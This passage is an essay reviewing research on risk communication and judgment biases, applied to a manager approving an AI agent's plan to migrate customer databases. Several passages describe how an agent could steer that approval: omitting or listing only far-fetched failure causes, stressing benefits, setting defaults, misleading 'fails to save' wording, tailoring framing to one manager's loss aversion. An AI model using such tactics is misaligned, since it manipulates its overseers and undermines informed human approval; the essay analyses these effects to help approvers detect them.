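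Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, gives some protection against ratio bias. Zhu and Feldman repeated four experiments on numeracy with 860 Americans and found that more numerate people showed slightly less ratio bias. Numeracy was linked to the difference between responses to frequencies and percentages when they used the full range of scores, but not significantly when they divided people into high and low groups. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, also found less ratio bias among more numerate students, and more accurate answers from people who took longer over these problems. But numeracy made no difference to the "1 in X" effect in Sirota and colleagues' data. A company therefore can't rely on a manager's mathematical skill to cancel the effect of every format.

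### Where ratio bias disappears

Some of the ratio bias found in the original studies was probably random error. In the usual design, the large bowl is never the better choice, so every careless answer in its favor counts as bias. Dale and colleagues' *Innumeracy and incentives* (2007) included choices where the large bowl was better. About 41% of choices showed ratio bias, but 25% were mistakes in the other direction.

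Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, tested the bias with larger prizes. In their first experiment, 23% of 166 students chose a 9 in 100 chance over a 1 in 10 chance, compared with 61% in the 1994 study. In the second, all 78 participants played one of their choices for real money, and the choices came in random order. Participants picked the worse urn about 7% of the time when it was the large one and about 10% of the time when it was the small one, so errors could account for all of the apparent bias.

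The original instructions may also have encouraged ratio bias. One set told participants that they knew the proportions were identical but might "have the feeling" that one lottery was less likely to produce a winner. When Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012) removed that sentence in *A methodological approach to ratio bias*, the share of people who treated the two lotteries as equal rose from 45% to 87%. In another experiment without that kind of sentence, the bias nearly disappeared once people could answer "no preference".

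These results cast doubt on ratio bias when people see two ratios together and have a reason to calculate. They may not apply to an approver who reads a single risk in a single format. Lefebvre and colleagues also tested that situation and found no consistent effect, but they had only 16 to 31 people per format and asked about prizes, investments and insurance. The "1 in X" meta-analysis and the clinicians' discharge decisions are better evidence about plan approval because they concern risks of harm.

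### One action or fifty

A denominator can also be a number of actions or a length of time. Suppose the agent asks permission for each of 50 moves, and each move has a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To keep the total risk at 2%, the agent would have to reduce the risk of each move to about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

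The chance that all 50 moves succeed also depends on whether failures share a cause. If there is a 2% chance that the copying script has a bug that would ruin every move, the chance of no failure is 98%. The expected number of failures is one, the same as when moves fail independently, but here either all 50 moves fail or none do. A manager needs to know which case applies and can't tell from "2% per move".

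In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein used seat belts to study how people respond to the risk of a single car trip and the risk of a lifetime of trips. The chance of death on one trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 100,000. Over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, the risks are roughly 1% and 33%. Among people who read the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who read the figures for one trip. A law requiring protection had the support of 78% of the lifetime group and 54% of the single-trip group. These were stated intentions and opinions, and people who intend to wear a seat belt do not always do so.

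Lifetime figures may keep people from treating a tiny risk as zero each time it comes up. They don't make wearing a seat belt more worthwhile, because a lifetime of driving also means fastening it 40,000 times. Carmen Keller and colleagues reported a similar result for floods in 2006. People saw more danger in a risk stated for 30 years than in one stated for a single year. A 1% annual risk amounts to 26% over 30 years.

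Describing a hazard over a longer period can make it seem worse, even when readers don't have to combine probabilities. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, found that people rated the risk of cancer higher when told it kills 36,500 people a year than when told it kills 100 a day. About a third of participants showed the opposite effect.

Dividing a risk into parts can make it look smaller. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people judged an outcome 0.70 standard deviations less likely when they read several separate probabilities for it than when they read the total. The difference shrank to 0.23 with a pie chart and disappeared when the researchers turned the task into a math problem. If a plan risks losing 0.5% of databases during copying, 0.7% during conversion and 0.8% during deletion, an agent that lists the three figures may therefore worry a manager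 less than one that writes "2%".

The 2% figure is right for a manager approving one move, but a manager granting standing permission for all 50 needs the risk of the whole series. Separate permission prompts don't show that total, and it is easy to forget after a run of moves without a failure.

### What guidance recommends

Guidance on these formats comes mainly from medicine. A 2021 guideline on shared decision making from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends using frequencies such as "10 in 100" rather than percentages, keeping the same denominator for every risk in a comparison, and stating the time period. Reviews for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which guide the tools that help patients choose a treatment, advise against the "1 in X" format.

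The meta-analysis by Sirota and colleagues supports the advice against "1 in X". The case for frequencies over percentages is weaker. The 2011 review by Akl and colleagues found that people understood frequencies better, but this was in problems about diagnostic and screening tests, where readers have to combine several probabilities. Also in 2011, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz tested formats for the benefits and harms of drugs on nearly 3,000 American adults, who understood percentages slightly better.

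Frequencies may also make readers more cautious, as they did with the clinicians, and there is no independent way to decide how frightening 20% should feel. A company can at least require the same format for each option, so that the format doesn't favor one of them. For the example plan, the agent would report 20 in 1,000 for moving and 50 in 1,000 for staying. It could also show both totals in a graph, since *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* found that graphs helped people who otherwise judged by the numerator.

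## Vivid worst cases and neglect of probability

The clinicians who read about 20 patients in every 100 probably pictured the violence, but a plan can call up a frightening image whatever number format it uses. If someone adds to the example plan that "a hospital could lose ten years of patient records", that sentence may influence the manager more than the 2% next to it. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. A pleasant image can have the opposite influence through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging both the risks and benefits of something from one overall feeling about it.

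### One feeling for risk and benefit

People tend to judge more beneficial things as less risky, although risk and benefit probably rise together in reality, because societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. People rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reasoned that if one feeling influences both ratings, information about either risk or benefit alone should also change how people judge the other.

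More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student's texts covered only risks or only benefits, and presented them as either high or low. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. The texts changed the rating they targeted in the intended direction only about half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, in 45% of cases, moved in the same direction in 23% and stayed the same in 31%.

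*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each text changed the rating it did not address.

| Subject of the text | Other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
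| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the effects on the two ratings correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.75 in the original. These are correlations between group results, so they overstate how closely one person's two ratings move together. The last row contradicts the prediction that reading about low benefits would make the technologies seem riskier. An agent that praises a plan's benefits may therefore make the plan seem safer, but describing the benefits modestly may not make it seem more dangerous.

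Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment showed that feelings cause the link. Someone who learns that an industry has a good safety record might simply infer that competent people run it. The evidence for feelings comes partly from another study by Finucane and colleagues, in which 54 Australian students rated 23 hazards. Students with about five seconds per rating showed a stronger negative relationship (an average correlation of −0.45) than those with no time limit (−0.33). The difference was only marginally significant. If it is real, a manager who approves plans in a hurry is more likely to assume the risks are low because the benefits are attractive, without checking.

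### Kisses, shocks and side effects

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that strong feelings make people react sharply to the difference between an impossible outcome and a possible one, but weakly to differences between intermediate probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) describes their shock experiment in *Probability Neglect*. Participants imagined facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The table gives the median amounts.

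| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, so paying $7 is about 70 times too much. Likewise, paying $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 is five times too much. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, similarly found that people wanted the same amount of money to accept a 1% chance of a shock as to accept a certain one.

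The kiss experiment did not replicate. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. The kiss was preferred by 35% when they imagined getting their choice for certain, and by 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting either. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found 51% for the certain kiss and 47% for the unlikely one, a small difference in the opposite direction. They did not retest the shocks, and fear may affect people's use of probability more than pleasure does, but the failed replication leaves the general theory with much less support.

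Another explanation does not involve feelings. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) point out in *Valuing Money and Things* that people can easily combine a probability with a sum of money, but not with a kiss or a shock, because those outcomes aren't numbers.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) tested this explanation in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* and asked whether people distort probabilities or ignore them. Eighty-two students at the University of Basel first stated what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as fever or memory loss. They then made 44 choices between medications with different side effects, and 44 matching choices in which they could lose the sums they had named. Suppose a student would pay 15 francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhea, and must choose between a medication with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing diarrhea.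 The expected costs are 2.25 and 2 francs, which favors the second medication. A student who ignores probability picks the first, because fever is less unpleasant. This follows the minimax rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Students made the same choice in the medical and money versions only 55% of the time. Prospect theory best described 95% of students when they chose between money losses. For side effects, it best described 29%, the minimax rule 31%, and neither did better than random guessing for the other 40%. Half of the students saw their own prices printed beside the side effects, and this made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that people merely lacked numbers. Side effects and money differ in other ways, but students were also less sensitive to probability when choosing between the more upsetting outcomes of either kind.

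Some people therefore seem to ignore probabilities while others distort them. The researchers measured the distortion with this weighting function:

w(p) = d × p^c / (d × p^c + (1 − p)^c)

Among students who saw no prices, the average values were c = 0.34 and d = 5.58 for side effects, and c = 0.49 and d = 1.72 for the matching money choices. The money values give a 2% risk a weight of 0.20 and a 5% risk a weight of 0.29, while the side-effect values give them weights of 0.60 and 0.67. A manager who reacted to lost databases as these students reacted to side effects would find both risks alarming and hardly notice that moving cuts the risk from 5% to 2%. This is only an illustration, since the formula described many of the students' medical choices poorly.

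### Listing the ways a plan can fail

A proposer can also raise the judged chance of failure by naming its possible causes, which psychologists call unpacking. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, and not of the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is:

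P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a general description A covers A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more prominent. Suppose "the move fails" has support 1 and "the move succeeds" has support 9, so a manager puts the chance of failure at 10%. If failure is split into "a network fault", "a damaged copy" and "any other problem", each with support 0.6, their total support is 1.8. With support for success still 9, the judged chance of failure rises to 1.8 / 10.8, or about 17%, even though the manager has learned nothing about how often moves fail.

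Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students to estimate how likely different causes of death were for a randomly chosen American. One group put the chance of an unnatural cause at 32% on average. Another group judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 53%. Their average for accidents alone was 32%, the same as the first group's average for all unnatural causes.

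Leaving out causes of failure can reassure people in the same way. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Those who saw a version with several major causes missing should have attributed about 47% to that category, but they attributed only 14%. An agent that omits a serious cause of failure therefore can't count on the manager to think of it.

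Unpacking is compatible with the finding that people judge an outcome less likely when they read several small probabilities instead of the total, because the tasks differ. People in that experiment received a number for each part and had trouble adding them, while people in unpacking experiments have to estimate the numbers themselves. The effect of unpacking also depends on which causes are listed. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples can lower the judged probability of the whole category, so an agent could make failure seem less likely by listing only far-fetched causes.

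An agent that honestly lists five ways the move could go wrong may seem to be proposing a riskier plan than one that writes only "the move could fail". This gives agents an incentive to leave out details. A company can reduce this problem by also requiring a list of what could go wrong if it stays, such as failing disks or expired software support.

### Sunstein's case against worst-case thinking

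Sunstein argues that vivid worst cases distort public policy. His first premise is that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people pay too little attention to its probability. Besides the shock experiment, he cites a study of radioactive waste, which provokes outrage, and radon gas in homes, which generally does not. Outrage affected people's sense of threat and their intention to act about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

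He also asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, the average rose from $71 for a risk of one in a million to $194 for one in 100,000. With a gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241. This smaller proportional increase fits the idea that vivid outcomes make people neglect probability, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a clearer pattern at Harvard, where the average rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description and only from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one, though some groups had fewer than 20 students.

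The second premise is that neglecting probability is a mistake. Sunstein accepts that ordinary people care about things that experts leave out, such as suffering or unfairness, and a more painful death may well justify a higher payment. But it doesn't justify paying nearly the same amount to remove two risks when one is ten times as large as the other. Precautions can also do harm. During the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, some people drove long distances to buy gas in Virginia, which Sunstein and Zeckhauser think almost certainly increased their risk of dying.

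The third premise is that public reactions shape the law. Voters demand protection from the dangers they can picture, and advocates know that a tragic story draws more attention than a probability. Sunstein concludes that governments will spend too much on small, frightening risks and too little on larger, duller ones. He favors institutions that make officials consider likelihood, for instance by requiring an agency to show that a risk is significant before regulating it. He still thinks governments should take fear into account, because it is unpleasant in itself and can lead people to take wasteful precautions.

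The surveys support the first premise better than the third. They mostly measured what people said they would pay, and Sunstein acknowledges that markets may correct some of this neglect of probability. Car prices, for example, reflect differences in the risk of serious accidents. The experiments also can't show how much of any government's spending results from vivid images.

### When a worst case deserves extra weight

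Irreversibility is one reason to give a worst case more weight. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice is worth less when people expect to learn more later, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. Suppose the agent wants to delete the original databases as soon as it has copied them, which would save $3,000 in storage over the next month. If there is a 1% chance that the company will discover damaged copies during that month, and losing the data would cost $500,000, keeping the originals is worth $5,000, so the manager should refuse the immediate deletion. This calculation uses the probability, so Sunstein's argument does not apply to it.

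Sunstein concedes that when nobody knows the probability of the worst outcome, people might do well to focus on it, as the minimax rule recommends. (Philosophers usually call this rule maximin because it maximizes the minimum payoff.) In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended such caution for cases in which people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives.

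The example plan does not clearly meet these conditions. Staying is hardly cautious when the company expects to lose 50 databases, and if both choices could conceivably destroy all 1,000, the rule can't rank them. A manager who can't estimate the probability of disaster can still calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the move has an unknown chance p of destroying everything and otherwise loses 20 databases as expected, while staying carries no such danger. The expected losses are equal when 1,000p + 20(1 − p) = 50, which gives a p of about 3%. If total loss would close the company, and the manager considers that ten times as bad as the number of databases suggests, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. A worse outcome should make the manager more cautious, but the manager still has to judge whether p is above or below the threshold.

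### Attractive plans and frightening ones

None of these experiments involved approving a plan from an AI agent, but they suggest that an agent could make a bad plan look safer by describing benefits such as a faster system, lower bills and happier customers, even if none of these affects the chance of losing data. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, information about benefits lowered judged risk by 0.62 points on a 10-point scale. The effect is probably greatest for risks the plan doesn't quantify, such as a long outage, because the manager has to judge them from a general impression.

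A frightening description can stop a good plan just as easily. The hospital in the example could lose its records whether or not the company moves them, and if its risk is average, leaving them in place is more dangerous. If a colleague who opposes the move mentions the hospital only as a risk of moving, the manager may refuse and leave the hospital worse off. The agent could present the same worst case for both options by replying that the hospital has a 2% chance of losing its records in the move and a 5% chance over the next year without it.

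## Acting or not acting, and reasons stated as gains or losses

Even a manager who sees both figures may hesitate to approve the move. If the hospital's records disappear while the agent is copying them, the manager's approval helped to cause the loss, whereas if they disappear from an old disk after a refusal, it can seem that the manager did nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. A manager with this bias gives extra weight to the 20 databases lost by moving, and may prefer to lose 50 by staying.

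### A vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine having a one-year-old child during a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. Participants marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept a rate of 9 per 10,000, but the average answer was 5.5. The average was 5.8 when the same people decided whether to support a law requiring vaccination.

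Other versions changed how a vaccinated child might die. The last column of the table applies the same tolerance to the example plan, where staying would mean losing 50 databases.

| Cause of death after vaccination | Highest acceptable rate (per 10,000) | Equivalent losses in the move |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 5.5 | 27 |
| Side effects, but only in a susceptible group that no available test can identify | 4.4 | 22 |
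| Side effects, but only in children with a high level of a certain chemical, again with no available test | 3.2 | 16 |
| The flu, because the vaccine sometimes fails | 7.1 | 36 |

The susceptible group should make no difference, because participants were setting a limit on the overall death rate, which already includes that group. Ritov and Baron think that people notice the missing information and want to find it before they act, even when they can't. An agent could cause the same reaction by reporting that copying destroys databases that have a fault no test can detect. The expected loss would still be 20, but a manager with the tolerance in the third row would now refuse the plan.

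People accepted more deaths when the vaccine merely failed, because the flu then caused the deaths. An agent might try to exploit this by writing that the move "fails to save" 20 databases. That would be misleading because, if the two risks are independent, about 19 of those 20 would have survived the year without the move.

These averages come from only about 20 people, whose answers varied widely. In a follow-up with 22 people, six accepted a death rate of 9 or 10 both with and without the susceptible group.

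### Harmful acts and harmful silence

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge someone else's behavior. In one story, John, a tennis player, knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it, hoping in both cases to win the next day's match. Of 57 students, 65% rated the silence less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated a silence as worse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or lets them blame the wrong driver, 68% judged the silence less harshly.

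Many of these students said that John did not cause the stomach ache by keeping quiet. The gap shrank in a version where John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it unprompted. Of the 33 people who saw John's intention as the same in both endings, 10 still thought recommending the dressing was worse than keeping quiet. In later experiments, people also said it mattered whether the harm would have happened if the person had been absent or had not known about it. A manager who leaves databases to decay in place can likewise argue that they would have decayed in the manager's absence, but this excuse is weak if the manager has just read the forecast.

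Another experiment came closer to an approval decision. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment would prevent that but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage. Forty-eight participants rated both options from the viewpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. In 13% of comparisons, participants rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the researchers swapped the two risks, participants favored the treatment, now the riskier option, in only 2% of comparisons. Some people will therefore accept a greater risk to avoid acting, but most in this experiment did not.

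Loss aversion could produce omission bias if people treat the result of doing nothing as their reference point. Harm the treatment causes would then count as a loss, and harm it prevents only as a gain. For 100 patients, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula values the 20 cases prevented at 14 and the 15 cases caused at −24, so everyone who fits the formula should refuse the treatment. Since people favored inaction in so few comparisons, most must have subtracted one risk from the other before deciding.

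Later research has confirmed the effect on moral judgments. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants rated the harmful act as more immoral than the harmful omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. They also saw the act as more intentional and more closely tied to the outcome. However, they expected slightly more regret after inaction, which fits poorly with the idea that people avoid acting because they fear regret.

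*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. The evidence on publication bias was mixed, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose harmful omissions because they expect others to condemn omissions less than harmful actions. If so, a manager might privately think the move is the better option and still refuse it, because they expect more blame for approving the loss of 20 databases than for losing 50 by not acting.

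### Objections to the vaccination studies

Connolly and Reb questioned in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003) whether the vaccination studies showed either an omission or a bias. One objection was that naming the highest acceptable death rate requires a complicated trade-off that people rarely make. Parents normally choose only whether to vaccinate, and a parent who would choose the vaccine may still give a cautious number when asked for a limit.

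Connolly and Reb instead asked people to rate how serious the same symptoms would be as side effects of a vaccine and as effects of a disease. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* reports that 60% rated them as equally serious and only 8% rated the side effects as worse. The paper's own later test also found no omission bias.

However, the severity ratings do not measure how parents feel about causing harm. A parent can believe that a fever is equally bad whatever its cause and still feel worse about having caused it. The objection to stated limits is stronger, and it makes the figure of 5.5 deaths a poor guide to how many people would refuse a vaccine. But that objection does not apply to the tennis story or the treatment for brain damage, where nobody had to name a limit.

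It is less certain whether omission bias applies to managers. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier study of theirs in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias, toward acting. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), they found that people judged a decision to change a production process more favorably than a decision to leave it alone, provided they didn't know the result or knew it was an improvement. Once they learned that the rejected option would have turned out even better, they judged the change more harshly than inaction. A software migration is more like a change to a production process than a vaccination, so the manager may lean toward approving it but face harsher criticism afterward if keeping the old system turns out to have been safer.

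### Inaction, the current state and the default

Refusing the move means both doing nothing and keeping the databases where they are. A manager who refuses may be showing omission bias or status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the two by inventing cases in which things would change unless somebody acted.

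In one set of stories, an investment manager asks two shareholders whether they object to switching to another company's stock. Frank does not object, so his holdings change, while Henry objects and keeps what he has. Each would have been $1,200 better off with the other choice. The 20 participants generally thought that Henry would feel worse, because he had acted. If people mainly regret change, Frank should feel worse.

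In the next experiment, 50 people adjusted the terms of options such as insurance policies until they seemed equally good, then chose between them. Different versions of the text changed which option was current and which required action. When people's choices changed with the option that required action, 72% of the changes favored inaction. When their choices changed with the option described as current, only 51% of the changes favored it. People had to press the space bar even for "inaction", so the effect depended on how the text described the choice, and clicking "refuse" can likewise feel like doing nothing.

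The current state did matter when the text required an action for either option, with 62% of the changes favoring it. Ritov and Baron recommend requiring a decision either way as more neutral. This should reduce omission bias, but their own result suggests that some preference for the current state would remain.

A default is the outcome that takes effect if a person does nothing. An agent, or the company that configures it, can set one in several ways:

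| How the agent asks | Result if the manager does nothing | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve the move" | The databases stay, and the company loses 50 | Omission bias favors staying |
| "The move starts at midnight unless you object" | The databases move, and the company loses 20 | Omission bias favors moving |
| "Choose: move or stay" | The agent waits for an answer | A preference for the current state may favor staying |

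Defaults have a larger influence than most frames. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Omission bias may be one reason, but people may also take a default as a recommendation or never notice that they had a choice, so silence until midnight is poor evidence that the manager approved the plan. The midnight default leads to the better result in this example, but it would be just as effective at getting a bad plan through.

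The agent can also try to make staying seem like the act through wording alone. "Approve the move" presents moving as the act, while "keep exposing the databases to decay" presents staying as something the manager does to them each day. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the company does keep paying for the old disks. The 1992 experiments suggest that a description can influence which option people treat as inaction, but they also changed the events in the story, so they don't show how much effect a change of verb would have. An approver can test such wording by asking how many databases each option would lose, which is 20 for one and 50 for the other.

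### When doing harm is worse than allowing it

To use the word "bias" here is to assume that the difference between acting and not acting has no moral weight of its own. Many philosophers disagree. In the 1980s Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people leaves a sixth to die elsewhere. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies in both, yet most readers think only the first rescue is permissible. Foot explained this by arguing that people have a stricter duty not to harm others than to help them. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that without this difference in duties, a person's life and body would not really be their own, because anyone could sacrifice them whenever it benefited others enough.

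In 1975, James Rachels challenged the moral distinction between killing and letting die with two imagined cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the other, a man plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally wicked and concluded that the distinction has no moral weight in itself. Shelly Kagan replied in 1988 that this doesn't follow, since a factor can matter in one situation and not in another.

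Spranca and colleagues side with the critics, especially Jonathan Bennett. Bennett argued that when someone brings about harm by acting, few of their possible movements would have had that result, whereas when someone fails to prevent harm, almost any other movement would also have failed to prevent it. This difference in numbers seems morally irrelevant. Spranca and colleagues add that defenders rely on intuitions about cases, which may come from the same bias the study found in students. This objection also applies to Rachels, who relied on an intuition about a case.

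Ritov and Baron offer an argument that does not depend on settling this dispute. Suppose someone must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, and the victims would be chosen at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the person does nothing, so they all have reason to want the person to act. The example plan has this structure if every database faces the same risks. Moving the databases would then cut each customer's chance of a loss from 5% to 2%, so a manager who refuses to move them to avoid harming customers is rejecting something every customer has reason to want.

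The argument fails once the agent knows which databases the move will destroy. Suppose all 20 are in an old format that the new system can't read. Their owners now face a certain loss if the move goes ahead and only a 5% risk if it does not, so they have good reason to object. A manager could reasonably say that the company must not destroy these customers' data to protect everyone else's. It would also be better to move the other 980 databases safely and leave the 20 in place, since the company should then expect to lose only one.

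A promise can also justify treating the two kinds of loss differently. If the company has agreed not to move the hospital's records without permission, moving them breaks the agreement even if it makes them safer. But the distinction does little to excuse someone whose job is to prevent the harm. A passer-by may have no duty to look after a stranger's data, but the company accepted that duty when it took the customers' money. Letting 50 databases decay after a clear warning would break that promise. A manager who doubts the warning has a different objection, to the forecast used as the baseline.

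### "Approve and save 30" or "refuse and lose 30"

An agent can use goal framing to argue for its plan by comparing acting with not acting. It can write "approve the move and we save 30 databases" or "refuse the move and we lose 30 databases", and the second version attributes the loss to the manager's refusal. Prospect theory seems to predict that the second version will be much more persuasive, because the 1992 formula assigns a value of 20 to a gain of 30 and −45 to a loss of 30.

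In the best-known early study, Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken gave female students pamphlets about breast self-examination in 1987. Some students read that women who examine themselves have a better chance of finding a tumor while it is easier to treat. Others read that women who do not examine themselves have a worse chance. Four months later, the women who had read the loss version reported more self-examination than those who had read the gain version or a pamphlet with neither set of arguments.

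Larger collections of studies have found very little difference between gain and loss wording. In 2007, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen combined 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, and in 2009 they combined 53 studies of messages about detecting it. Gain wording was slightly more persuasive for prevention, with a correlation of 0.03 between wording and persuasion, and loss wording was slightly more persuasive for detection, with a correlation of 0.04. If half of all readers agree with a message, a correlation of 0.03 means that about 51.5% agree after the more persuasive wording and 48.5% after the other. Even these differences came mostly from studies of dental hygiene for prevention and breast cancer for detection.

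In a 2012 meta-analysis of 94 studies, Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff found that gain wording had a somewhat larger effect than loss wording on preventive behavior, with a correlation of 0.08, but neither wording was reliably better at changing attitudes or intentions. In 2020 Robin Nabi and colleagues examined whether emotions might explain the conflicting results. Gain messages produced more positive feelings and loss messages more negative ones, but the direct effects on persuasion were again very small.

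Charles Dorison and colleagues tested goal framing during the pandemic with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some read that following health advice could protect them and other people, and others read that ignoring it would endanger them and other people. The researchers reported in 2022 that the loss wording made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their intentions, support for policies or search for information. An agent that warns of losses may therefore make a manager more anxious without making approval more likely.

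Most of these studies measured what people said, but *Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement* (Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured actual purchases. It covered almost 500,000 visits to a German online fashion store in autumn 2020. A banner read either "Secure your discount" or "Don't lose your discount". Average spending differed by less than 0.1% between the two versions (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.8%), and the share of visitors who bought something hardly differed.

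The average may combine opposite reactions from different shoppers. Bauer and colleagues invited some of the shoppers to keep a 15% voucher or gamble it for a chance of a better one, and used their choices as a rough measure of loss aversion. They trained a program to predict loss aversion from details such as a visitor's browser and device. Loss wording raised spending by 4.0% among visitors the program classed as more loss-averse and lowered it by 2.9% among the rest. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the groups was.

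The researchers estimate that showing the loss banner only to the first group would have raised revenue by 1.6%. Their interval of 1.4% to 1.8% is too narrow because they calculated it by repeatedly drawing random halves of the same data. If the result holds up, an agent that learns how a particular manager reacts could gain more by tailoring its wording to that manager than by using loss wording with everyone.

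### Threatened losses and advice from AI

A company can also frame the approving manager's own pay as gains or losses. It could give the manager a bonus for each successful migration, or grant the full bonus in advance and deduct from it after each failure. The total pay can be the same either way, but the deductions make a failure feel like a loss.

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, tested how the prospect of gaining or losing money affects people's willingness to hand a task to an AI system. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred a human assistant, even after seeing that the AI performed better. When poor performance lost them money they already had, they delegated to human and AI assistants at similar rates, which is still not ideal if the AI is the better assistant. The result held for tasks of varying complexity and for different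 amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to people being more aware of the situation when they face a loss.

In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) expected a similar result but found the opposite. After a tedious coding task, 200 German students chose either an algorithm or a human expert to make an investment for them. Half had earned €5 and could lose €3 of it, with a 30% chance of a loss if they chose the algorithm and 40% if they chose the expert. The other half had earned €2 and could gain €3, with a 70% chance of a gain under the algorithm and 60% under the expert. Both groups therefore faced the same possible final payments with the same probabilities. The expert was the worse choice, but 23% of those facing a loss chose the expert, compared with 9% of those hoping for a gain.

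The experiments may conflict because Bockstedt and Buckman's participants were paid for performance on a task, so the threat of a loss gave them a reason to study it more closely, while the German students had nothing to work out once they had read the odds. For the students, the threat may only have made the decision feel more serious, and Bizer and colleagues note that people tend to avoid algorithms more when the consequences seem grave. If this explanation is right, deductions from pay might help when a manager has to study a complicated plan, and do harm when the manager only has to choose between two stated risks. Neither experiment tested this, and both concerned who should do a task, not whether to approve a plan that an AI system had already written.

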